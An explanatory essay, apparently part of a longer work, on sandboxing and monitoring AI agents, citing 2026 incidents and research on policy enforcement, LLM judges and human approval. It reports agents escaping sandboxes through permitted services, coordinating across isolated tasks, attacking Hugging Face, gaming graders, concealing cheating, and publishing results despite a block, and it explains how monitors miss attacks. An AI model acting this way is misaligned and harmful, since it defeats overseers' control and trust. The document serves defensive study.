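On 20 September 2026, an agent in training at OpenAI sent messages out of a sandbox that was supposed to have no internet access. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the agent was working on an information-search task and sent queries to a public chatbot through a network service that the sandbox allowed. OpenAI had announced stronger controls a month earlier, and acknowledged that the incident "exposed a gap in our controls over network restrictions".

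The channel resembled the bill in the 1973 note more than the load on the machine, because the agent had permission to use the service and used it to carry something the service wasn't meant to carry. Transitivity failed because a confined program could call an unconfined one that passed its messages on. Complete mediation also failed, because the network restrictions didn't cover everything the permitted service could do for the agent.

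An agent that asks an outside chatbot for information probably wants the answers. Those flowed inward, so secrecy may not have been the main concern. Lampson's rules are about data getting out, but data coming in can also make a training run go wrong.

*OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that the monitoring worked quickly. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the training run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

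The agent could therefore use the channel for up to about 162 minutes, whereas a working automatic stop could have closed it after 12. At a steady rate, it could send more than 13 times as much information in the longer period. Limiting a channel's speed protects a secret only if something also limits how long the channel stays open.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and later described a new way to stop them. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's 18 November statement, a central system can now block a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The servers that run the model enforce the order, so stopping it no longer depends on each research project having built its own off switch correctly. If the central system fails, output from the most advanced research models also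 stops, which is a fail-safe default.

### Training without the internet

The September incident also led OpenAI to train its most advanced models on a stored copy of the web. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, calls this an "offline world". *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI will keep this restriction until better safeguards exist, and that Anthropic cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations on 9 October.

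The stored copy works like the 1973 remedy for files that two programs share. A request for a certain page can itself carry a message to a live website, but the site's owner can't tell which stored pages a model reads.

This is close to total isolation, but tests still need some outside connections so that staff can run and watch them, as Constantin explains. Those connections are like Lampson's operating system, which the customer can't confine and has to trust. The tasks also run on shared equipment, and when OpenAI had its strongest models test the new defences, agents in separate isolated tasks could still signal to one another.

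Isolating a model is much more practical in training than in use. A model can learn to search using an old copy of the web, because pages that are a few months out of date make little difference to its training. The invoice agent, however, needs today's invoices and has to send payments to a real bank.

However, training breaks the first of Lampson's rules, that a confined program must have no memory between calls. The purpose of training is to change the weights so that the model keeps something from each exercise. After the run, the company takes the weights out of the offline environment and may release the model to the public. If the training material included confidential documents, some of their contents could leave with the weights, even if every network restriction held.

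## Rules a monitor can and cannot enforce

Even a monitor that no agent can edit or bypass can't enforce every rule. It watches the agent's actions and must decide whether to allow each one before it takes effect, but an agent can break some rules without any single action revealing the violation.

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows which rules a mechanism can enforce by watching a program's steps and stopping the program when the next step would break the rule. The result covers reference monitors, firewalls and most of the protection built into operating systems. It does not cover tools that analyse a program's code before running it, because they can also learn what the program might do in other circumstances.

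### Schneider's three conditions

A run is a sequence of steps, possibly infinite, and *R* is the set of all runs the agent could produce. A policy *P* is a condition on the whole set, and *P(R)* is true if the agent satisfies the policy. A monitor observes only the run in progress, so it needs a test *p* that applies to one run at a time, where *p(r)* is true if the run *r* is acceptable.

A monitor can enforce the policy only if three conditions hold:

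1. The policy amounts to applying the test to each run separately. *P(R)* is true exactly when *p(r)* is true for every *r* in *R*.
2. Nothing that follows can undo a breach. If *t* is a finite run and *p(t)* is false, then *p(tc)* is false for every continuation *c*, where *tc* means *t* followed by *c*.
3. A breach shows after a finite number of steps. If *p(r)* is false, there is a number *i* for which *p(r[..i])* is false, where *r[..i]* means the first *i* steps of *r*.

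The second condition is there because a monitor can't see the future. If it let a bad beginning pass in the hope that later steps would put things right, the program might stop before taking them. Computer scientists call a policy that meets all three conditions a safety property, in a narrow technical sense of "safety". For a single run, the definition comes to this:

*p(r)* is false if and only if there is an *i* such that *p(r[..i]c)* is false for every *c*.

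In other words, every unacceptable run has an opening stretch that no continuation can rescue.

Schneider's simplest example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor starts in the state "no file read" and moves to "file read" when the program reads a file. That second state has no transition for sending, so the monitor stops the program the first time it tries to send a message. The monitor has to store only whether the program has read a file.

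A rule must meet the conditions for a monitor to enforce it, but meeting them is not always enough. A rule that nobody may wait more than a certain number of seconds for a resource is a safety property, since the breach happens at a definite moment. But time keeps passing after the monitor stops the program, so the monitor can't prevent the breach. Basin (2012) refined the theory by separating the actions a monitor can stop from those it can only observe.

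### Information flow

Rules about information flow fail the first condition. To tell whether a letter to supplier A gives away supplier B's price, a monitor would have to compare it with the letter the agent would have written if B's price had been different. Noninterference requires this comparison, but the monitor sees only the letter the agent actually wrote.

Stopping runs can even create a leak. Suppose the agent might write either a warm letter or a cool one, whatever B charges, so A can't infer B's price from the tone. If a monitor stops every run in which B's price is high and the letter is warm, A can infer from a warm letter that B's price is low. Removing runs from a set that satisfies a safety property can't violate that property, because every remaining run is still acceptable.

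A monitor can still enforce a stricter rule in place of the real one, and Schneider notes that all monitors meant to control information flow do this. For example, it could refuse to send A anything once the agent has read B's quotation. This would keep B's price out of any letter to A, but it would also block every harmless letter to A for the rest of the task.

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) proved in *Local Allow, Global Deny* that a cleverer monitor of the same kind can't avoid this drawback. In their example, a scheduling assistant may tell people which times are free, but its answers may not depend on why the other times are busy. Two runs might have the same free times, but with a busy hour that is an ordinary meeting in one and a confidential interview in the other. If the assistant offers Tuesday in the first run and Thursday in the second, and only the reason for the busy hour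 differed, its answer depended on information it wasn't allowed to use. Yet each offer is true and would be fine by itself.

The rule applies only to comparisons between runs, so a single run can't break it. A monitor that judges runs one at a time and never raises a false alarm therefore can't flag any run, no matter how intelligent it is. To detect violations, a system has to compare runs or accept false alarms. None of the six guardrail products that Pandey and colleagues surveyed compared runs. Even comparison gives only statistical evidence about a language model, because two of its answers may differ by chance.

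### The invoice agent's limits

A monitor can easily enforce "no payment above $200" because the amount is in the request. To enforce "no more than $500 a day", it has to keep a running total, so that after two payments of $200 it allows only $100 more until midnight. It has to add each payment to the total before it considers the next, or two requests that arrive together might both pass. The total must also include payments by any helpers the agent starts. The date has to come from a trusted clock, or the agent could change it to get a new allowance. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) includes the trusted clock requirement in its analysis of a similar daily cap for an assistant that handles email and payments.

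| Rule for the invoice agent | What the monitor would have to know | Can it enforce the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| No payment above $200 | The amount | Yes |
| Contact with two named hosts only | The destination | Yes |
| At most 30 actions per task | The number of actions so far | Yes |
| At most $500 a day | The day's total and the date | Yes |
| No notes kept for later tasks | Where the agent is writing | Yes |
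| Pay every approved invoice eventually | What the agent will do in future | No |
| Keep B's prices out of letters to A | What the agent would have written at other prices | Only by enforcing a stricter rule |
| Pay only genuine invoices | Whether the supplier is really owed the money | Only through a substitute, such as a matching order |
| Do not take on goals of your own | Why the agent acts as it does | No |

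A monitor can't enforce the rule that every approved invoice must be paid, because the agent could always pay later, so no step shows a breach. A deadline would make a breach detectable, but a monitor that can only refuse requests still couldn't make the agent pay. Ray gives a related example, in which every payment must eventually have a confirmation. A monitor can't take back a payment if the confirmation never comes, and blocking the payment would also stop an agent that was about to confirm it. The company can avoid this problem by changing the rule to require confirmation before payment.

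"Pay only genuine invoices" has the right form for a monitor to enforce, because a payment on a fake invoice happens at a definite step and nothing later undoes it. The rule still fails, because a request to pay a fake invoice can look exactly like a request to pay a real one. Ray deals with facts like whether an invoice is genuine by first imagining an oracle, which always gives the right answer, and then asking what changes when a fallible judge replaces it. With an oracle, the monitor could enforce the rule perfectly. The invoice company has only its order records, which would expose an invented invoice but not one for which a dishonest employee had created an order.

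A rule against the agent having its own goals is even harder to enforce. The $180 payment to the wrong account was consistent with four explanations, and investigators could distinguish them only by rerunning the case with something changed. Like a rule about information flow, a rule about goals is partly about what the agent would have done in different circumstances.

A monitor can enforce all the limits in the table on steps, network, memory and spending, but it can't enforce the two rules the company probably cares about most, the one on genuine invoices and the one on goals. The enforceable limits partly make up for this, since a $500 daily cap limits how much the company can lose to fake invoices in a day.

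### Why phone apps are easier

Phones also have monitors, and their policies are easier to write because an app's developer knows in advance what the app will do. An analyst can examine the app's code to see whether it needs the permissions it asks for. An agent has no fixed code to examine. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that the agent has only a request in ordinary language.

Some requests, such as posting one comment on a web page, lead to a clear policy, but others are vague. If a clerk types "Sort out the March invoices", a colleague would probably know whether that includes paying them, but a monitor needs a policy that specifies whether payment is allowed.

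The permissions an agent needs can change partway through a task. If an agent working for a clerk finds that a supplier has billed twice, and the clerk asks it to write for a refund, it now needs permission to send email. The clerk has to grant that permission, so the policy now depends on the clerk paying attention.

Even when the task is clear, a monitor may not be able to tell what a single action is for. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a mismatch between the tasks that users authorise and the files, network connections and processes that operating systems handle. Its proposed system would make an agent declare its task in a structured form before starting, and would then create only the interfaces that the declaration covers. The monitor could then compare each action with the declaration. Someone would still have to make sure the declaration says what the user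 wanted, and the design assumes that declarations come from a trusted source.

A monitor can recover some of a command's meaning by observing what the command does. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds back its network requests. It records which files the command reads and writes, works out how data may have moved, and keeps the changes only if the policy permits them. If the agent copies a confidential list into a report, *Tether* treats the report as confidential too and blocks its upload, although it would have allowed the same upload command before the copy.

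Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope on two benchmarks for coding agents, and it wrongly blocked 4.7% of harmless runs. Sistla and colleagues counted only runs whose every action the system could trace, and they refined the policy using runs from the benchmarks, which makes the perfect score less impressive. They also found that no formal monitor could judge 28.2% of runs on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other, because doing so required understanding the content. For example, an agent might put harmful code into a file it has permission to edit, which a monitor that tracks files can't distinguish from an ordinary edit.

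### Translating instructions into policies

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes an automatic translator that would turn the user's instructions into a formal policy. The monitor, which is ordinary software, would then enforce that policy. For the invoice agent, "Pay routine invoices from our regular suppliers" might become a rule that allows a payment if the supplier is on a list, the amount is at most $200 and there is a matching order.

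The paper also defines a translation as correct if the instruction and the policy permit exactly the same actions in every state the system can reach. Nobody knows how to test this. Software can work out what the policy permits, but what the instruction permits depends on what its words mean, such as whether an invoice for $190 of champagne is "routine". If a model makes that judgment, the test is only as reliable as the model.

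The paper therefore proposes a weaker goal. Researchers would need to define words like "sensitive" for the particular system, since instructions seldom do. They might restrict how people write instructions and policies so that the two can be compared reliably. They would also have to limit how far a translation can stray from the original, and update it as the task changes. The paper lists all of these as open problems.

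Checking that a translation is well formed is much easier than checking that it is right. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports on a benchmark in which models translate descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. The output was well formed 96.1% of the time, but GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, captured the intended meaning in only 24.8% of cases. A model trained specially for the task reached 34.2%. These are old models, and current ones probably do far better. But the benchmark could count the errors only because it included correct translations, which a company translating a new instruction does not have.

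Companies can check their policies for particular kinds of error. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) checks for requirements that no rule represents and for rules that no requirement justifies. If a condition is missing from the policy, according to the paper, "runtime enforcement cannot recover the missing intent". Mondl and Maisel (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, use language models to draft and criticise policies in a loop. On MedAgentBench, a set of medical tasks, their policies covered substantially more of the written requirements than earlier hand-coded rules did, though a rule that covers a requirement can still misstate it.

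Mathematical proof also helps, within limits. Sistla and colleagues proved that, however many actions the agent takes, their policy of 24 rules guarantees seven general properties, including that secret data never leaves the local machine. Such a proof can expose a rule that defeats its own purpose. But a person has to choose the properties, and may choose badly or forget one. The proof also covers only Tether's simplified description of each action, so it depends on the system describing commands correctly. Schneider likewise warned that the rule against sending messages works only if whoever wrote it has identified every way the program could send one.

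Policies take a long time to write, even for ordinary software. Sistla and colleagues note that security specialists spent around five years developing practical policies for SELinux, a system that restricts what programs on Linux can do. An agent's user, however, may want a new policy several times a day.

### A second model as judge

A company can skip the translation and have a second model compare each action with the user's request. Because this model can read the request itself, it might flag the champagne as odd.

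Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a judge of this kind for the company's coding agent. The judge sees the user's messages and the actions the agent requests. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the judge into a bad decision, and hides the files and web pages the agent has read because they might contain planted instructions. When the judge refuses an action, the agent can look for a safer approach. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the program escalates to a person.

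In Anthropic's tests, the judge wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% of a small sample of 52 dangerous actions that agents had actually attempted at the company. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up some work hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the work's history. Vague instructions are hard to translate, and they also mislead a model that reads them directly.

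Sistla and colleagues ran this judge on the runs they had used for Tether. It caught 91.6% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. When they gave it their written policy, it blocked fewer harmless runs (3.5%) but caught slightly fewer attacks (89.2%). Its verdict on the same run could change between attempts. The comparison favours Tether because it leaves out the runs that Tether couldn't trace. For the runs that require understanding the content, a judge may be the only automatic check available.

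A stricter judge misses fewer attacks but blocks more useful work. Ray put a small model in front of an agent as a judge, and successful attacks fell from 4.7% of runs to 0.4%. But the judge blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A second judge blocked only 12% of calls, and its effect on attacks was too small to distinguish from chance. Larger models may offer a better tradeoff between missing attacks and blocking useful work, though they would not eliminate it.

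The judge may also fail at the same moment as the agent. In another of Ray's experiments, a single short misleading text raised the share of violations missed by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of 11 judges. An invoice that fools a company's agent may therefore fool the judge too. Hiding the invoice from the judge reduces this risk, but then the judge can't tell whether the invoice looks genuine.

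A monitor that judges one action at a time can also miss a series of steps that each look acceptable but together lead to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports this problem from internal use of a model that works for long periods. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reviews the whole run and can stop it for the user to inspect. When the company replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated those they missed as low in severity. Reviewing the whole run gives the monitor more evidence, but it still relies on judgement, so a correct decision is not guaranteed.

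### Human approval

Many agents ask a person before they do anything risky, and people usually say yes. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. These rates alone don't show that users are careless, since most requests may be harmless.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one ordinary request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while Anthropic's judge blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

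The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so people may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also used the study to justify making the judge the default. But the fall over a session fits other researchers' findings on fatigue. The same users who refuse 3% of permission requests reject 39% of Claude's proposed plans, which suggests that they do read when asked about the work as a whole.

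Approval also fails when people turn it off or can't tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files (a few reports involved both). Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also described agents that did more than expected while staying within the workspace they were allowed to use. The study cautions that repeated approval may come from tiredness or pressure to deliver, so a system that learned its permissions from past approvals could wrongly treat them as consent.

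Better information helps people judge an agent's requests. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested 80 people on 960 requests. In one scenario, a user wants an outside auditor to receive only the totals from some supplier invoices. The agent copies the full rows into a file and then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

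| What the person saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The last step, which only reorganised it, may have had no effect, because the estimated difference ranged from 20 points better to 4 points worse. With the best screen, people still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests and took twice as long as with the short description.

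*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether it helps to have users set rules in advance, while they are fresh. The 113 participants had no professional software background. Those who decided on each action individually let through about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, while those who first wrote standing rules let through about 60%. The second group had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them, and 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead had a person's approval. The rules reduced the number of approval requests from 18 to about 11, but the study's design doesn't show why people approved more of the excessive actions.

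It would make sense for the invoice company to save the clerk for the few decisions where the clerk knows something the monitor doesn't. For example, the clerk could phone a supplier about a changed account number. The monitor can check the amount and supplier on every $40 payment, whereas a clerk who had to approve them all would probably stop reading after a few dozen.

Enforcement therefore transfers to AI agents almost intact. Schneider's conditions do not depend on what kind of program takes the steps, and a running total can limit an agent's spending as well as any other program's. But the policy has to come from a different source. A phone's monitor gets its policy from a developer who knew what the app was for, and a web shop's pricing rule comes from the owner who set the prices. An agent's policy has to come from a sentence someone has just typed, and so far no translator, judge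 or tired clerk can reliably supply what that sentence leaves out.

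## How a model differs from hostile code

Engineers developed sandboxes and monitors largely to contain programs that somebody might have written to do harm. They could usually assume that such a program's behaviour was fixed, that its author had decided its purpose, that it would not become more skilled, and that its author had not helped build the sandbox. Malware authors can get around some of these assumptions (a virus can fetch new instructions over the internet), but much everyday security work depends on them. All four assumptions are weaker for a language model, although a company that runs a model has powers over it that nobody has over a virus.

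### Fixed behaviour

Two copies of an ordinary program normally do the same thing given the same input. A laboratory can therefore examine one copy of a suspicious file and warn everyone about the rest, and a scanner can search other machines for the same instructions.

Signing also relies on this. A publisher computes a short fingerprint of a file and signs the fingerprint with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the file is the one the publisher signed. If a reviewer has read and approved the code, a valid signature shows that the approval applies to this copy too.

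A company can sign a model's weights in the same way, and changing even one of the billions of numbers would make the check fail. Attestation extends the check to a remote machine. A chip in the server measures the software and weights as they load and signs a report, which a customer can use to confirm which model is running. With attestation, the invoice company could detect an unannounced change of model by the provider.

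Nobody can read a model's weights and list what the model will do, so a signature on the weights can't show that someone has approved its behaviour, as a signature on reviewed code can. The same signed weights might pay a supplier correctly on Monday and pay a stranger on Tuesday because someone planted a line in an invoice. The provider could also attest the harness and the system prompt, which would rule out some causes of a change in behaviour, but it could not attest the invoice in advance.

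Ordinary programs also respond to their input, but an engineer can often establish limits that hold for every input. If a calculator's code contains nothing that opens a network connection, no sum will make it open one. Scanning a weights file can find ordinary malicious code packed in with the numbers, but no scanner can establish that a model will never request a payment to the wrong account.

### Fixed intent

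Once analysts work out that a virus steals passwords, they can predict much of what it will do next. But a model's behaviour can serve one outcome at the start of a task and another a few hours later. The best evidence of this comes from the July 2026 incident in which agents in OpenAI's cyber evaluations broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's August technical report on the incident includes several measurements of the agents' behaviour.

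The ExploitGym evaluation had 898 tasks, in each of which an agent had to show that it could exploit a certain software flaw. Its creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible, and no model had solved 198 of them (22%) across many attempts. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they improvised a message board on a shared service, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

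That is a very strong association between being stuck and looking for help outside the task. It doesn't show how much of the effect came from being stuck, because agents with hard tasks also run for longer, and OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to use the board. The figure also doesn't show how agents with impossible tasks usually behave, because it counts only tasks on the board and so leaves out agents that never went there.

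Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, give some idea of the second group. They spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, which evaluates AI models, and read records of the incident with the help of AI. They did not check OpenAI's figures, but they too found that the agents that looked for a way to cheat had usually received an impossible task. Only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had started used the main board.

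The agents that did join were easily drawn into activities outside their task. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack on Hugging Face began, over 90% soon took part, some perhaps only briefly. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. Some ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help the others. An investigator who knew only what OpenAI had asked each agent to do would not have predicted this.

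### How reward can teach a model to look for gaps

OpenAI traces part of this behaviour to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader scores the results. Training then adjusts the weights so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The grader often sees only the outcome, and that can go wrong when a task has no permitted solution:

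1. The model attempts the task many times, but a tool it needs is missing.
2. The honest attempts fail and score zero.
3. One attempt finds a gap in the surroundings, gets the required result through it, and scores one.
4. Training makes the whole successful attempt more likely, including the search for a gap.
5. When another tool is missing, the model is a little more likely to search again.

In a simple form of this training, each attempt counts in proportion to *r* − *b*, where *r* is its score and *b* is the average score for the task. Suppose 99 honest attempts score zero and one attempt that breaks the rules by using a gap scores one. The average is 0.01, so the rule-breaking attempt counts +0.99 and each honest attempt counts −0.01. An impossible task gives the model only rule-breaking successes to learn from, whereas a task it could solve properly would also have produced some honest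 ones.

OpenAI found real cases of this. In one, an agent had to make a post on a test website show a particular time, but its interface had no way to set the time. The agent gained more control over the machine than OpenAI had intended, changed the time, and received the reward. In another, an agent was supposed to reconstruct a piece of software without seeing the original, but it obtained the original, copied it, and was also rewarded.

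OpenAI reviewed the model's written reasoning and found that this sort of probing had increased over part of one training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly the same, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't meant to share, rose sharply.

One would expect a rise during training if reward was reinforcing the habit. But the model was also becoming more capable, and a more capable model may find more gaps even without searching more. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI could train a second model on the same tasks with the impossible ones removed, or without rewarding attempts that used a gap. The published measurement has no such comparison. It also covers only part of one run, and OpenAI chose what to look for after it knew what had happened.

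After the incident, OpenAI also built a test of how often a model tries to compromise systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall below 1% of the baseline when the model ran with the harness and system prompt that OpenAI gives its customers, in place of the plainer prompts it uses in research. (OpenAI names the harness as ChatGPT's in one passage and as that of Codex, its coding agent, in another.)

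Changing what surrounded the model made a large difference to what it tried to do, which is good evidence against treating intent as a property of the weights. A signature on the weights would be equally valid in both conditions. The experiment changed the harness and the prompt together, however, so it can't show which mattered more.

The figure is also a ratio, so the number of remaining attempts depends on the baseline. If a model tried to compromise outside systems in 20% of research runs, 1% of that would be one run in 500, or 40 attempts in 20,000 runs. In July, a single agent started the main message board. A better prompt could make such an incident much rarer and still not be safe to rely on.

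### Fixed skill

A sandbox that holds a virus today should still hold the same file next year unless somebody finds a new flaw in the sandbox, because the virus will not find one by itself. A company that puts a new model into last year's sandbox has no such assurance, even with the same settings, because the new model might find a flaw that the old one did not.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of one of OpenAI's models, compares it with its predecessor on the same cyber tests.

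| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on real systems, easy | 14% | 63% |
| Attacks on real systems, medium | 15% | 30% |
| Attacks on real systems, hard | 17% | 39% |
| Attacks on real systems, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Complete attacks from planning to recovery | 27% | 59% |

In December 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and a successor had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, though some unintended starting access helped them. GPT-5.6 Sol had never taken over that network.

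In an earlier case, OpenAI asked a sandboxed model, built for long tasks, to improve a public benchmark and post its results only on the company's internal chat. The benchmark's instructions said to publish results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Previous models had given up when the sandbox blocked them, but this one kept trying, found a weakness after about an hour, and published its result.

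An agent's skill depends on how long it may work and whom it can work with, even when its weights are fixed. Wijk and colleagues think that the agents on the message board achieved things that one agent of similar ability probably could not have, however long it ran. A claim that a sandbox is secure is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the model, the time allowed and the number of copies that might be able to communicate. The invoice company thus has reason to treat a change of model as a change to the whole system's security, even if the new model seems only to be better at reading invoices.

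Because models become more capable, it is also hard to build up evidence of safety over the years, as other industries do. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes written safety arguments before any advanced training run, but acknowledges that the complexity of new capability levels makes it difficult to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Engineers can keep using old measurements of a wing because air behaves the same way each year, but a safeguard that held against one model may fail against a more capable one.

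### Separate origins

An antivirus program and a virus normally come from different people, so a weakness in one has no particular reason to appear in the other. But copies of a model have the same weights and therefore the same weaknesses, so one copy is a poor monitor for another.

The investigation of the July incident had to rely on a similar arrangement. Wijk and colleagues had more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It missed some of the tampering that they later found. They attribute this mainly to how complicated the activity was, and nothing suggests that the model was hiding what its copies had done. But if it had been, using another copy to check would have been an unreliable way to find out.

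Models are also beginning to build and test the systems that contain them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) predicts that models will soon do most security work, "including defending against other models". Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, explained in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* why a tool's origin matters when it is used to make other tools.

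Thompson's example was a compiler, the same kind of program as in Hardy's story:

1. Somebody alters the compiler so that, whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password. Anyone who reads the compiler's source code, the text its programmers wrote, can see the alteration.
2. They add a second alteration, which makes the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both alterations again.
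3. They compile this version once, and then delete both alterations from the source code.

The source code is now clean, but the compiler in use still contains the secret password and will pass it on to any new compiler built with it. Reading the source code of the login program or the compiler won't reveal the password. Thompson's moral was that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", a standard that very little code would meet.

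If a model writes the code for a sandbox, any flaw it puts in is in the source code, where a person can look for it. In that respect, the company is better off than the victim of Thompson's compiler attack. The flaw may still be hard to find, particularly if most of the reviewers are also models.

Training is closer to Thompson's case. A model can write training examples for its successor or serve as its teacher, and what the successor learns is stored in weights that nobody can read. An unwanted habit could pass from one generation to the next this way without anyone intending it. OpenAI evidently takes this possibility seriously, since the changes it announced after the July incident include stronger filtering of training material written by models and alignment tests for models that serve only as teachers.

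Unlike a virus, which is finished before it reaches a defender's sandbox, the model behind most of the July attack was partly formed by one. It trained during a period when agents could use gaps in OpenAI's research environment to reach the internet and leave each other messages. OpenAI closed some of those gaps, and agents running the model then found new ones in the same service.

David A. Wheeler worked out how to detect Thompson's attack by testing a suspect compiler with a second compiler of independent origin. An engineer compiles the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler, uses the resulting compiler to compile the same source code again, and compares the final output with the suspect compiler bit by bit. If the suspect compiler matches its source code and the second compiler doesn't contain the same attack, the final output and the suspect compiler should be identical.

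Comparing outputs works only when there is one right output, so it doesn't work for code written by models. Two honest models given the same description of a sandbox will write different code. A company can instead use checks that don't depend on who wrote the code. A mathematical proof that the payment monitor never sends more than $200 can be trusted even if a model wrote it, provided that the program that checks the proof is sound. That program can be small enough for people to examine, as James Anderson required of a reference monitor.

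Using a model to test containment gives better evidence of flaws than of their absence. When OpenAI had its strongest models attack its new containment, they found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. OpenAI could confirm each of these flaws whether or not it trusted the models. A test that finds nothing is much harder to interpret, because the model may have missed a flaw or may have found one and not reported it. A company could learn something about the model by planting a few flaws and counting how many it reports, although a model that recognised the planted flaws could report only those.

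### Training the occupant

The differences so far have favoured the attacker, but a model's developer can change its inclinations with some success, which no security team can do with a virus. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to talk a model into forbidden cyber work, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found that its long-running models became worse at remembering their instructions as a task went on, and that training them to remember kept their behaviour within bounds for longer.

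These large gains leave the outer defences with less to stop, but they don't guarantee refusal. Astra still complied with about one request in 12 on those tests. Refusal tests also measure only how a model responds to someone else's bad request, so they don't show whether it will go beyond what a good request calls for.

Developers can't treat training simply as a remedy, because it also reinforced the probing. OpenAI is now adding rewards for aligned behaviour across more of its training and requires models to pass alignment tests before staff may use them. The rewards will work only if the grader detects bad attempts. If it detects only the clumsy ones, training will favour less clumsy attempts.

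### Reading the reasoning

Unlike malware, a model can produce a reasoning trace that describes its plans. In July, the agents wrote openly in their traces about how to hide their cheating from the automated grader. They seemed not to expect the grader to look at their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent's reasoning showed an intent to deceive people.

OpenAI now monitors much more of this material. Its system runs detectors that need little computing power on the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, then passes anything suspicious to automated investigators that need more, which examine the reasoning and the actions together. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. It also says that the system, had it been running, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke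 into Hugging Face. That is plausible given how candid the agents were, but this is an easy test because OpenAI designed the system after studying the same incident.

A model's written reasoning can still mislead, as Ezell and colleagues warned. If a developer penalises the model for what a monitor finds in that reasoning, the model could learn to hide its plans.

### Replaying a run

Analysts can rerun a virus in a laboratory, and a developer can rerun an agent. But when OpenAI replayed its long-running model's earlier misbehaviour with new safeguards, it cautioned that the model might not repeat that behaviour, partly because of chance and partly because OpenAI could not perfectly reconstruct the environment.

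Chance matters most for rare behaviour. If an agent does something in a fraction *q* of runs, the probability of seeing it at least once in *n* independent replays is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs, this probability is about 63% after 100 replays and reaches 95% after about 300. A few clean replays are therefore weak evidence that a fix for rare behaviour worked.

Replays also need an accurate record of the original run, and accounts of the July records differ. OpenAI observed attempts to falsify records of the agents' actions, but found that none had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they received from OpenAI showed, in places, a different action from the one the agent had taken. All the cases they found were small tests, though they could not rule out others.

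The model must also still be available. By the time Wijk and colleagues arrived, OpenAI had shut down the model behind most of the attack, so they could not run it. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. The shutdown was a sensible precaution, but it ruled out the experiments that might best have explained what the model did.

### Rolling back and stopping

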